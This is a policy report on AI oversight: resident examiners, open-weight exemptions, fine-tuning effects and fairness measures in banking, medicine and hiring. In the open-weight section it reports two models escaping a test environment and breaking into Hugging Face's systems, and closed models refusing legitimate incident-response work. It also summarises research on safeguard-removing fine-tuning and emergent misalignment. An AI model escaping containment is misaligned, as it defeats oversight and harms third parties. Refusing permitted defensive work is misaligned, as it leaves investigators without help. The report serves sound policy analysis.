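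Unicorn gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and specialists from a national laboratory have 30 days to examine a version without its safeguards. In the story, the specialists get further with cyberattacks than the company's own testers did, far enough to cross a threshold in Unicorn's framework. The examiners send a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. It pauses internal use because its own framework requires it to. The regulator can issue an emergency order only for imminent and severe harm that existing standards did not anticipate.

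This is a sensible way to give examiners influence without letting them run the company. Its weak point is the approval of the framework, because examiners will have little to enforce later if the regulator accepts high thresholds at the start. The scenario is fictional and Unicorn cooperates throughout, so it can't show how the system would work for a company that contested every finding.

### How the originals have worked

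Resident examiners notice things that annual auditors miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks and suddenly takes two. An outside auditor who saw only the finished report might not know about the change.

But access has not always been enough. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan when the bank suffered its 2012 derivatives loss. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had found many of the problems and had the legal power to act, but were slow to do so.

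Nuclear regulators have had similar trouble. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant for decades. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by December 31, but the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

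Examiners at AI companies would face the same pressure, since delaying a major model by a month could cost its developer a lot of money. They might also hope to work for the company later, probably at several times their current salary. The NRC moves its resident inspectors after a limited number of years so they don't grow too close to the plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. The drawback is that each new examiner would need months to learn how the company works.

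Staffing looks manageable. Unicorn is the twelfth company in the scenario to come under the law, so 12 teams of 10 to 12 resident examiners would total 120 to 144 people, plus the testers. That is about twice as many people as the OCC had at JPMorgan alone, although a large bank has far more employees and lines of business to watch.

| Arrangement | Staff | Access | Powers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
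| Large banks | Resident teams, sometimes dozens of people | All of the bank's affairs | Can order a bank to stop a practice | Fines; removal of managers |
| Nuclear plants | At least two residents per site, plus visiting specialists | The whole plant | Can order a shutdown | Fines; loss of license |
| June 2026 order | National security agencies | A covered model for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None to block a release | None in law |
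| EU Code and AI Act | Commission staff; outside evaluators | Developer's reports; the model on demand | Can restrict or recall a model | Fines of up to 3% of revenue |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Resident team of unstated size | All facilities and models | Not specified | Liability for defense AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 10–12 residents, plus separate testers | Internal records; the model without safeguards | Can enforce the company's framework; emergency orders | A pause in using the model; penalties for false reports |

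The 2026 limits on bank examiners have also weakened the form of supervision that AI reformers want to copy. A law on AI examiners would have to state their powers in full, because a reference to "bank-style supervision" would now give them less power than it would have a few years ago.

### Bias and the federal procurement rules

None of these arrangements does much to test for discrimination. The American benchmark measures cyber capabilities. The November document limits its examiners to national security and expressly keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists five areas of risk, none of which is discrimination. The European Code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four dangers they must always assess. The AI Act's detailed requirements on biased data are in the rules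 for high-risk uses, which lawmakers delayed.

There is a reasonable case for this division of work. Whether a model can help build a weapon depends mostly on the model, while its bias in hiring depends heavily on the employer's prompt and applicants. But national security examiners would already have the access that outside bias testers lack, and running a few paired tests on each new version would cost very little.

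Federal procurement rules do address bias, but in a different sense. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, means a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means the developer should not build partisan views into the model's answers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to avoid. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. If a vendor fails to comply, an agency can cancel its contract and charge it the cost of removing the model. These consequences are firmer than those a developer faces for a bad result in the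 cyber review.

An agency could borrow the paired test to check a model for political neutrality. Suppose it asks the model 100 times to argue for a tax cut and 100 times to argue against one, and the model refuses 2 requests of the first kind and 12 of the second. The z-score is about 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This would be useful evidence of a political slant in refusals, but it wouldn't show whether the arguments were equally good. Many political questions also have no agreed neutral answer to compare with.

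Political slant and hiring bias can occur separately, so a model that passes a test for political slant could still rank women below equally qualified men. An agency that bought the résumé-ranking tool would therefore need to run a separate hiring test, and it has good reason to, because Title VII also applies to federal agencies as employers.

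## Open-weight models: who tests and who answers for changes

Government reviews of frontier models depend on a developer that controls its model and can fix it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. The US government has mostly left open-weight models alone. In 2024 a federal agency advised monitoring them instead of restricting them, and in 2026 the White House reportedly excluded them from its new review.

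### The 2024 advice to monitor

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of powerful models whose weights are public. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, carried out the study and received 332 comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

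The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It also considered their benefits. Small companies and researchers can build on models they couldn't afford to train, and a hospital or bank can use a model without sending its data to an outside company.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence on particular risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider acting when a risk crosses one. The time officials have to decide depends on what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If open models are six months behind and a closed model becomes dangerously good at cyberattacks in January, officials have until about July to decide whether to restrict open releases. If confirming the result takes four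 months, they have two months left to make that decision.

The plan's main weakness, which NTIA acknowledged, is that evidence of danger may appear only after someone has built or released a dangerous model. Once an ability is available in an open model, removing it from circulation may be impossible.

### The reported exemption of 2026

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework White House staff previewed for AI companies on August 4, 2026, covers only closed-source models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include open models later. All three reports rely on unnamed sources.

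The White House didn't explain the exemption, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which could make a safety review pointless. The exemption may also encourage American companies to compete with China's cheap open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the national cyber director said on the day of the briefing that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice.

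The argument about safeguards is weak, because the review measures what a model can do. Testers can examine a version without safeguards, so the result still holds if someone later removes them. OpenAI went further before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested that version, and found it less capable than one of its closed models.

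Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, makes a better argument in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). People will create thousands of variants of an open model, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days and still make the variants look government-approved. He would test the deployed system, including its tools and network access. That makes sense for a bank or a hospital. But a test of the original still shows the minimum its variants could do, and the government can use the result to prevent harm only if it has it before the model is released.

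The argument about competition is harder to assess. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for an American review, so a 30-day wait would slow only their American rivals. But American developers could also decline a voluntary review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a former Biden adviser who thinks the exemption itself could help Chinese open-source companies.

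### The European exemption and its limit

The EU exempts open models from three AI Act duties, but only if they are not among the most capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, developers of exempt models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, architecture and usage information, under a license that lets people use, change and share the model without monetization. It must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

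The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The American exemption reportedly has no such limit, so it would cover an open model that matched the best closed ones.

The EU's approach is more sensible for catastrophic risks, but it may leave ordinary deployers with less information. Developers of open models can skip documentation of how they trained, tested and validated their models, and a bank may not be able to learn this from the published weights.

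### What open release removes

Sector rules usually assume that someone supplies a product under contract. A bank that licenses a model can negotiate the terms, but a bank that downloads one typically gets only a standard license, and common open licenses disclaim all warranties. The bank could get a contract by paying a cloud company to run the model, but that company didn't train the model and may know little more about it than the bank does.

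The developer also loses track of who uses the model. A device maker that discovers a fault can usually contact the hospitals that bought the device, but the developer of an open model can only publish a warning. A hospital may not see the warning, especially if it bought the model as part of another company's product.

Recall is harder still, because people who already have the weights can keep sharing them after a website deletes them. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a system for sending files directly between users. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

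### What open release adds

Openness also solves some problems validators have with closed models. Anyone with suitable computers can test an open model, repeat someone else's audit and inspect its internals for the cause of a bad result. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that this scrutiny can make open systems more secure.

An auditor can also check that the version in use is the one that passed. Software can calculate a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. If the hospital's file has the same hash as the audited file, the weights are identical. But a different hash doesn't show whether the change matters. For example, storing the weights less precisely so the model runs on cheaper computers changes the hash but may hardly affect the answers.

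The lack of enforced safeguards in open-weight models can be useful. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, closed models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, according to Brookings. The company used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

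### One model, fine-tuned three times

Suppose the bank, the hospital and the employer in the running example download the same open model. The bank fine-tunes it on old credit memos, the hospital on doctors' summaries, and the employer on past applications and recruiters' decisions about them.

| | Bank | Hospital | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the result | Its own validators, if it follows banking practice | The hospital; the FDA also reviews the evidence if the tool is a device that needs authorization | The employer, if it has to defend the tool in court; an outside auditor in New York City |
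| What counts as new | A change that could affect performance or materiality | A new medical use, or a significant change to an authorized device | No general rule, but a different ranking is effectively a different test |
| Who holds the test data | The bank: borrowers' files and repayments | The hospital: patients' records | The employer: applications and job performance |
| Who is liable first | The bank | The hospital, or a company that sells it the tool | The employer |

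The bank gains some control because its validators can insist that it retrain its own copy. The validators also have more to check, such as whether the old memos overlooked problems that later caused defaults. Someone other than the team that fine-tuned the model should do these checks. SR 26-2's advice on customizing vendor models fits this case well, even though the guidance excludes generative AI.

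If the hospital's version of the model is a medical device, its maker is whoever built it for that medical purpose, not the developer of the general-purpose original. Under FDA rules, a company that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety or intended use also counts as a manufacturer. It is less clear how the agency would treat software that a hospital builds only for its own patients. Licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for their own practice don't have to register as manufacturers, but a hospital that sold its tool to other hospitals would have a much weaker claim to special treatment.

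Other companies may use the same original model, but only the employer has this version, so the employer can learn little about it from their validation studies and bias audits. The employer's own study would have to exclude applicants if the training data included decisions about them, because the model might otherwise score well just by repeating those decisions.

All three organizations will probably keep their fine-tuned copies private, and the hospital can't publish patients' records as test data. Outsiders can therefore examine the original model but not the versions that affect borrowers, patients and applicants.

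An injured patient might also sue the original developer. The license probably wouldn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, but the patient would have to show that the fault was in the published model. Experts could check by running the published model and the hospital's fine-tuned version on the same records. If the published model omitted a drug allergy from 2 of 500 summaries and the hospital's version did so in 25 of 500, the fine-tuning would seem to have caused most of the omissions.

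The EU uses computing power to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties. The usual threshold is one-third of the computing power that the original training used. If nobody knows that figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A common estimate of training compute is:

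operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (short pieces of text)

If the original model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of hospital records takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/100,000 as many. The hospital would need about 33,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

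A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not face all of the Act's obligations. That is fair for paperwork about the original model, but the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the original's test results still apply. The employer in this example would have separate duties in the EU once the delayed rules on high-risk uses take effect, because ranking job applicants is a high-risk use however little training the model needed.

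### How fine-tuning changes test results

Several experiments show that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behavior. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that training on a single prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, weakened the safeguards of 15 open models. In a test covering 44 types of harmful content, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of requests before the training and 93% after. The training was a deliberate attack, so the result shows how easily someone can remove safeguards but doesn't show what happens in ordinary use.

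Betley and colleagues (2025) found a less predictable effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, whereas the original almost never did. In the version *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% for a newer model. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect by fine-tuning small open models on bad medical advice, and up to 40% of the answers were harmful. These results show that faults in narrow training data can affect a model's answers on other subjects, although a hospital wouldn't knowingly train a model on bad advice.

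Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards too. Cisco's 2025 report on AI security described tests of three versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had adapted for medicine, finance and law. The adapted versions were more than 22 times as likely as the original to produce harmful answers. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because an original rate of 0.1%, for example, would rise only to 2.2%, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that even trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup led to surprising variation in safety results. A developer should therefore test the exact copy it will use, because another copy made from the same data may behave differently.

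There is less direct evidence on how fine-tuning changes bias in hiring, lending or medicine, because most of these studies measured harmful answers. Fine-tuning could still make the employer's model more biased. If its recruiters advanced 30% of men and 24% of women, a model that copied them perfectly would have an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, whatever the original model's ratio was.

The employer can use a paired test to measure the effect of its fine-tuning. Suppose it runs 1,000 pairs of résumés through both the original model and the fine-tuned version. The original recommends only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 20 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in another 20, so there is no gap. For the fine-tuned version, the counts are 60 and 20, a gap of 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2.3 to 5.7. This is good evidence that the employer's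 fine-tuning caused the bias. With a closed model, the employer could make this comparison only while the vendor still offered the original.

### Proposals for adapting the rules

A component list would record which original model a product contains, its hash, and what data and methods people used to alter it. Since 2023, federal law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a similar list of software components. Lists would partly make up for the inability to recall released models, because a hospital that read about a fault could check which of its tools were affected. NTIA also describes model cards, which explain a model's intended uses and test results. But these documents can be incomplete or wrong. A company that combined several downloaded models may not know where they all came from, and a card describing tests of the original model could give false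 confidence in an altered copy.

Staged release means giving access to a few people first and widening it as they look for problems. A developer might offer the model through its own servers for three months, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if testers find nothing serious. This could catch general faults, but it only delays publication, which can't be undone, and early testers are unlikely to try every use that a bank or a hospital will. The weights can also leak during the restricted stage. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them online.

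A third proposal would put duties on hosting platforms. NTIA notes that the government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Platforms are easier to regulate than millions of users, and the largest models often need commercial data centers. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, so even a $50 test of each would cost over $100 million. A platform facing liability might remove small developers' models rather than test them, and determined users could still share files directly.

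Testing duties could instead begin with whoever alters or deploys the model. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends that each organization take responsibility for the risks it has the information or ability to assess. Under this principle, the employer would test for bias in its own rankings, while the original developer would test for general abilities such as hacking. Anyone who fine-tuned the model, however little computing power that took, could be required to rerun the developer's published tests and report any result that got worse.

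This seems to fit existing sector rules best, but many deployers lack the staff to do it. A small clinic couldn't run hundreds of safety tests, but a company that sold it the fine-tuned tool could, and the clinic would then only need to check a sample of its own patients' summaries. The duty also wouldn't deter someone who altered a model to attack a power grid. Only the original developer, or a government that reviewed the model before release, could test for that danger in time, and the reported American exemption leaves the job to the developer.

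## Where the sectors agree, where they differ and what would have to change

A bank, a hospital and an employer that fine-tune the same open model face different rules about when to test it, what to look for and what to do if it fails. The table compares those rules with the government reviews of frontier models. The row on employment tests describes the 1978 Guidelines, which the EEOC voted to rescind in December 2026.

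| Practice | Trigger | Subject of the check | Who checks | Threshold | Changes to the model | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model risk management | First use of a model | Concepts, outcomes, performance in use | The bank's own independent reviewers | The bank's choice, based on materiality | New review if the change matters | The bank limits or rejects the model; examiners act only on unsafe practices or violations of law |
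| Fair-lending test (Upstart) | Agreement with advocacy groups | Approvals and interest rates by estimated race | Outside law firm | Ratio below 0.90, or standardized difference above 0.30 | Repeat test on new versions | Search for an alternative, which the lender could refuse |
| Medical device review | Medical purpose, before sale | Safety and effectiveness for that purpose | FDA, using the maker's evidence | Equivalence to an older device, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | New authorization, unless an approved plan covers the change | No sale; later, recall or court action |
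| Care-management study | Researchers' access to data | Illness at equal risk scores | Researchers, then the developer | None | No rule | Voluntary correction |
| Employment test | Adverse impact | Whether the test is job related | Employer, then a court | Four-fifths ratio and statistical significance | No general rule | Liability |
| New York City audit | Use of a covered hiring tool | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Auditor the employer hires | None | New audit every year | Nothing for a low ratio; fines for not publishing |
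| June 2026 federal order | High score on a cyber benchmark | Cyber capability | National security agencies | Classified | Unclear | No power to block release |
| EU Code and AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Four named dangers | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer's own risk tiers | Similarly safe models can skip outside evaluation | Restriction, recall or fines |

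### What the sectors share

Bank validators, FDA reviewers and industrial psychologists all start from the stated purpose of what they evaluate. The developer of a general language model can't state one, but each deployer can, usually in a paragraph. For example, "Draft credit memos for commercial loans under $5 million, for a loan officer who also reads the file" is specific enough to test.

All three sectors also check tools more closely when they can do more damage. Banks rank models by materiality and the FDA sorts devices into classes by risk, while employers had to validate a test only if it had an adverse impact. The popularity of this approach is weak evidence that it catches more faults, because it was partly meant to save money. Fry recounts that the approach spread in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought too much regulation was holding industry back. It also depends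 on somebody ranking the uses honestly, which is hard to ensure when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, as employers do in New York.

Most of these regimes require documentation and some monitoring after launch, but the information often stays inside one company. European meat inspection handles this better. According to Fry, farmers and slaughterhouses must share information about food risks with each other, and a sign of risk in an animal or carcass leads to further examination. If AI governance copied this, a hospital that found its AI-written summaries were omitting drug allergies would tell the model's developer, who would warn the model's other users. Such a rule wouldn't guarantee equal protection everywhere. Fry notes that countries under the same European food rules still measure and evaluate risks quite differently.

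### Where they differ

The FDA acts before a product goes on sale, bank examiners monitor a bank for as long as it operates, and employers mostly answer in court after someone complains. The best timing depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so developers have to check beforehand whether it helps people build weapons. A court can compensate a wrongly rejected job applicant, but only if the applicant finds out what happened. Approving the model before sale would do little for that applicant, because the fault may be in the employer's own prompt.

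The sectors also differ on whether reviewers must come from outside the organization. Banks may use their own reviewers, as long as those reviewers are independent of the model's developers, while New York requires an outside auditor. Murray favors using both because internal and external auditors often have different skills, so one may catch what the other misses. If an organization can afford only one, the choice should depend on who bears the losses from mistakes. Banks bear their own, which gives their reviewers a reason to be strict. Outside review is more useful for employers because they mostly don't bear the losses from their mistakes.

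The sectors also differ widely in the demographic data they have. Employers often ask applicants for their race and sex, though many applicants don't answer. Hospitals can use patients' records. Most lenders outside the mortgage market have to estimate race from names and addresses. The developer of a general language model has no applicants or patients. It can still run paired tests, which need only invented signals of group membership, but only a deployer can calculate selection rates for real people.

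Even with perfect data, the sectors would judge a gap between groups differently, and a model can pass one of their tests and fail another. Lenders and employers compare selection rates, device reviewers look mainly at errors, and the care-management researchers compared patients' needs at the same score.

### One model, three tests

Suppose the employer's model selects applicants for interviews. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 250 in group B are qualified. In both groups, the model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the rest.

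| | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 | |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 100 of 500 | 150 of 750 | |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | Ratio of 0.70: fails the four-fifths rule |
| Error rates (qualified rejected; unqualified selected) | 20%; 20% | 20%; 20% | Equal: passes |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 57% | Unequal: fails equal predictive value |

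An applicant from group B could rightly complain about the ratio of 0.70. The employer could answer, also correctly, that a qualified person has the same 80% chance of being selected in either group. A recruiter would also be right to add that interviews with group B waste more time, since 43% of the people the model selects from that group are unqualified.

A more accurate model would bring the predictive values closer together but lower the ratio of selection rates, so it would not settle the argument. If the model selected 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of the rest, the predictive values would be 90% and 75%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. A perfect model would select 500 people from group A and 250 from group B, a ratio of 0.50. The original model has the highest ratio of the three partly because it wrongly selects more people from group B than from group A.

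### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these measures:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of a group that is qualified, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people the model selects who are qualified. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people the model selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified people it rejects. The equation gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and ⅓ × 0.75 × 0.8 = 20% for group B.

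Suppose the employer wants a predictive value of 80% in both groups and still wants to select 80% of qualified applicants. The false positive rate for group B would have to be ⅓ × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 7%. An unqualified person in group A would be three times as likely to get an interview as one in group B, and the ratio of selection rates would drop to 0.50. If p differs between the groups and the predictive values are equal, at least one of the error rates must also differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never selects an unqualified person.

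Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants supports both statements. Of these, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates.

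In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. The first of their three conditions is calibration. For example, among applicants given a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% in each group should be qualified. The other two conditions are that the average score of qualified people is the same in both groups, and that the average score of unqualified people is also the same in both groups.

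The example shows why these conditions conflict. A calibrated model's average score for a group equals the share of the group that is qualified, so it must be 0.50 for group A and 0.25 for group B. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, the same in both groups:

group A: 0.50y + 0.50x = 0.50

group B: 0.25y + 0.75x = 0.25

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the model is certain about everyone and always right. If both groups had the same share of qualified people, the two equations would be identical and an imperfect model could satisfy them. A model can meet all three conditions only in these two cases, and can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human judgment, so the employer would face the same limit if it went back to recruiters.

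Both results assume that the record of who is qualified is correct. Suppose that record comes from biased supervisors, and 150 of the 750 people in group B recorded as unqualified would do the job well. If the model selects 20% of those 150, as it does of the other 600, it selects 230 of the 400 people in group B who are actually qualified. That is 58%, compared with 80% in group A, and the employer's test of error rates would not have shown the difference. The care-management algorithm had the same kind of fault.

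### Choosing a measure

A reasonable choice of measure depends on what happens to the people the model selects. The theorems don't show which measure is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend none. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. She also shows how unequal errors can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk rating raises a sentence from two years to five, and the false positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group, people in that group who would not have reoffended serve 0.6 years longer on average. In care management a high score brings help, so the worst error is to miss a sick patient, and the hospital should compare how ill patients in each group are at the same score.

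In hiring and lending, selection rates are useful for flagging possible bias but are a poor basis for concluding that it exists. A ratio of 0.70 should lead the employer in the example to check whether the ranking predicts performance. It does, since a qualified applicant is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified one, but the employer would still need to look for an alternative with a smaller gap.

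The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. In the example, even a perfect model would fail the four-fifths rule, which gives this argument some support. That is a good reason not to treat a low ratio as proof of discrimination, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring the ratio, because employers use it to find out when they need to justify a test.

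A regulator can't sensibly demand that a model pass every test, but it can require deployers to choose a measure and explain the choice before they see the results. Otherwise the employer in the example could publish only its equal error rates. Fry argues that official definitions of risk reflect views about whose interests matter most. The same is true of fairness measures, so regulators should set a default measure for each sector and require companies to justify using a different one.

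### Who should do what

The table below follows the principle in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that whoever can assess a risk should do so. The principle also covers abilities an organization could develop, so a large developer can't avoid a test by never learning how to run it. The costs are rough and assume $100 an hour for staff, one cent for each model answer and $300,000 a year for each examiner.

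| Practice | Who | How to adapt it | Rough cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Developer; regulator repeats them | Test without safeguards, before release | Specialist staff and up to 30 days' delay | Can measure ability; little evidence on harm prevented |
| Notice of changes | Developer | Version numbers; 90 days' access to the old version | Running two versions at once | Indirect: small changes can alter behavior greatly |
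| Inventory and materiality | Deployer | One entry per use; track how far staff rely on outputs | A day per use, or $800 | Long use in banks; no figures on losses avoided |
| Validation | Deployer | Check facts and omissions in free text | 200 memos at 30 minutes each, or $10,000 | Measures quality well; banks with validators have still failed |
| Paired tests | Developer and deployer | Deployer uses its real prompt | 1,000 pairs run five times, or $100 plus staff time | Strong for the effect of a name or label; blind to neutral criteria |
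| Selection rates and search for alternatives | Deployer | Vary prompts and models, then confirm on new files | About $30,000 for 200 prompts; up to $1.75 million for Upstart's monitor | Upstart's monitor found models with smaller gaps |
| Equal-score test | Developer of the tool; large deployers | Turn summaries into ratings | 2,000 summaries at five minutes each, or $17,000 | Strong: exposed a bias that accuracy tests missed |
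| Change control plan | Product maker; regulator approves | Rerun fixed tests on each new version | 330 hours of doctors' time per round | Little so far |
| Outside audit | Regulator assigns the auditor | Guaranteed access to data; central payment | Depends on the tool | An experiment in India supports assigning auditors; New York shows the limits of letting clients choose |
| Resident examiners | Regulator | Written power to require a fix | $36–43 million a year for 12 companies | Mixed, from banks and nuclear plants |

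The cheapest bias tests are also among the best supported by evidence. A regulator with little money could start by requiring paired tests that use the deployer's real prompt, and either selection rates or an equal-score test, depending on how the model is used. Resident examiners cost far more and are easier to justify for the few developers whose mistakes could harm people everywhere.

Developers need duties of their own partly because many deployers can use the same model. The *Profile* lists correlated bias and correlated failures among the factors that could make harm severe. If ten employers use ten different models with independent errors, and each model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten use the same model and it gives the applicant the same result every time, the chance is 20%.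 No single employer could tell from its own data that the others were rejecting the same applicants, so the developer or a regulator has to check.

The *Profile* also recommends that developers update their main risk checks before each decision to go ahead with a major stage of development or release, and record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did. This takes little effort and would give examiners a record to review. It would work better if developers also appointed the risk owners that Murray recommends. He lists discrimination, national security and malware among the risks that need an owner, and notes that AI companies don't normally appoint them.

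Deployers have the longest list of tasks. A small clinic can leave most of them to the company that sells it the tool, but a deployer that writes its own prompt for a general model has no vendor to do them. That is a good reason for regulators to publish free test files and simple instructions.

### Reasons to test after the federal retreat

Federal agencies now put much less pressure on companies to test for bias. According to Venable, the CFPB told Congress in the spring of 2026, before its new lending rule took effect, that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had also ended disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate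 Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the FTC's argument that these cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

A search for direct evidence will miss most accidental bias in language models. A biased manager may write an incriminating email, but unintended bias leaves no such record. A paired test comes closest to direct evidence, but it is unclear whether the agencies would accept one as proof of intent.

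Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, and former EEOC leaders consider the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer could stop testing because of the opinion and then lose in a court that doesn't follow it.

Even so, some employers will decide that testing no longer pays. Suppose testing costs $15,000 a year and would prevent a $1 million lawsuit. If the chance of that lawsuit is 2% a year, testing saves an average of $20,000 a year. If the federal retreat lowers the chance to 1%, testing saves only $10,000 a year, which is less than it costs.

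The effect will probably differ by test. Paired tests, which look for disparate treatment, keep most of their legal value. Hospitals should want to run equal-score tests anyway, because these help them find their sickest patients. Selection-rate tests could lose the most value, since an employer with plenty of good applicants gains little from learning whom it wrongly rejected.

Employers also have to be more careful about how they use the results. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said a decision is unlawful if demographic data motivate it even in part, and that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know employees' race and sex. An employer that switched to another prompt solely to improve its ratio could therefore face a claim from applicants who were rejected as a result. It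 would be safer for a separate team to hold the demographic data and compare prompts before anyone uses them on real applicants. The team would recommend a new prompt only if it also predicted job performance at least as well as the old one, and would record its reasons.

Lucas's commission has also made it harder for federal workers to challenge a biased tool together. On December 7 it voted to stop considering their class complaints, which they must now take to federal court. An employee who complains alone may struggle to prove a disparity in a promotion tool's results, because it shows up only across many people.
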